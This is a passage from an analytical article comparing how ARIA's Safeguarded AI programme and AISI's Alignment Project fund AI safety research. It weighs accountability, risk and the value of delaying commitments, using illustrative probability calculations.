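A single director also gives the public someone to question. Dalrymple explained in an interview why he had dropped the machine-learning award, and anyone can compare his reasons with his original thesis. Nobody has the same responsibility for what the Alignment Project's 60 grants achieve together. But this advantage weakens when directors leave before the results are known. Dalrymple has stepped down, and ARIA no longer lists Ammann in the programme's team. It has also moved the programme from the Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space to another, called Trust Everything, Everywhere. After these changes, it would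 be hard to say who should answer for the promises made in 2024.

### How much better must the combined result be?

A simple calculation shows what a funder gives up by choosing one design. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for either programme.

Suppose the same money could pay for ten independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success, or for one design that needs three separate parts to work, each with a 60% chance. The ten projects produce

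> 10 × 0.2 = 2

successes on average. The design succeeds with probability

> 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or about 22% of the time. To match the ten projects on average, it must be worth 2/0.216, or about nine times as much as one small success.

The design is also riskier. It has a 78% chance of falling short, while the chance that all ten small projects fail is about 11%.

A success could plausibly be worth nine small ones. If the relational database is the right comparison for ARIA's modelling language, it could be worth hundreds of ordinary research projects. The required value also falls quickly if a good director makes each part more likely to work. If each part has an 80% chance of working, the design succeeds about 51% of the time and needs to be worth only about four small successes.

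The calculation ignores partial success. If each part is worth one small success even when the other two fail, the parts are together worth 1.8 small successes on average before anybody combines them, and the complete design again has to be worth only about four. Dalrymple thought success in any one area would justify the programme, and the chip verifier is useful without the rest of the toolkit. But a half-finished database would be worth much less if nobody had defined the language it was meant for.

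It also assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently. If one shared assumption determines whether all three work, the chance that they all work rises from 22% to 60%, but the chance that none work rises from about 6% to 40%. But some of the ten small projects might also duplicate one another or produce good results that nobody uses.

### What one plan can get wrong

An error in one part of the programme's design has already affected other parts. All nine pilot teams lost the chance of a second phase because one assumption about access to dangerous AI models failed, and cancelling the machine-learning organisation left the platform teams without a maintainer for their software.

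Independent grants don't protect researchers from every decision their funder makes. In February 2026 the government said the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer. By August, AISI was telling applicants it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had been preparing a proposal was no better off than an applicant to ARIA. But the 60 existing projects could carry on, because none of them depended on the second round.

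Dalrymple's worldview also limited who could take part. The programme favoured category theory and formal guarantees, so a researcher who wanted to study the inner workings of language models had little reason to apply. The Alignment Project funds work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, so it is less likely to have missed the right approach altogether.

The Alignment Project is not fully independent of Dalrymple's way of thinking, however. Bengio was scientific director of Safeguarded AI and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and his non-profit won one of its grants. AISI has described how reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, but not what part the advisers played or how it handled this connection. In a small field, the same people tend to be advisers, reviewers and applicants, whoever designs the competition.

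ARIA's theory call gave researchers a reason to adapt their proposals to the planned language, but Abate and Giacobbe were already working on the subjects ARIA wanted. If most grantees were like them, the programme did little to distort their research, but it also added less than it seems to have. ARIA can't easily claim both that it left academics free to follow their own interests and that the work would not have happened without it.

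When a field has few experts, one funder can also occupy many of them. Yoshida and Giacobbe have each helped to lead two of the programme's projects. Both are probably good choices, but their time is limited, and verification start-ups now want the same kind of expert. ARIA also tried to attract newcomers to the field, but it has not published how many came.

The wider field of AI alignment had plenty of applicants. AISI turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it had shortlisted. At the fund's average award of £450,000, ARIA's £18 million could have paid for 40 of them. The rejected proposals were presumably weaker than the winners, and some may not have deserved funding at all. Still, when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award, AISI was about to choose among the shortlisted projects in an open competition that ARIA was already helping to fund, and ARIA put the £18 million into its own toolkit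 instead.

### What waiting was worth

ARIA's best decision under the single plan was to delay its most expensive commitment. Another illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose that when the machine-learning competition opened, there was a 60% chance that the £18 million organisation would prove unnecessary. If ARIA had committed the money immediately, it would have wasted

> 0.6 × £18 million = £10.8 million

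on average. By waiting until the answer was clear, it saves that amount, less the cost of the trial phase. ARIA offered up to £1 million to teams writing proposals, so the average saving is about £9.8 million. Even a 6% chance that the organisation was unnecessary would have been enough to justify spending £1 million to find out.

This leaves out the applicants' unpaid work and the harm from delay. In the 40% of cases where the organisation is needed, it starts late, which is a serious drawback in a programme that ends in 2027. On these numbers, waiting is still the better choice unless the delay does more than about £24.5 million of damage.

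An organisation that proved unnecessary might still have produced something useful, such as trained researchers or a good model for governing an AI laboratory. If these benefits were worth a third of its cost, the average saving would fall from £9.8 million to £6.2 million.

The largest omission is that waiting may not reveal the right answer. If general-purpose models turn out to be poor at training controllers that come with safety guarantees, ARIA will have cancelled something the original plan needed.

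Responsive funders can stage their spending too. According to CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the Canadian part of the Alignment Project, four Canadian projects received $165,000 for one year, with the possibility of a second. A funder that makes small, separate grants has less to gain from staging, because no single mistake can cost it more than its largest grant. The largest grant in the Alignment Project's first round was £1 million, the same amount ARIA set aside to help teams write their proposals.
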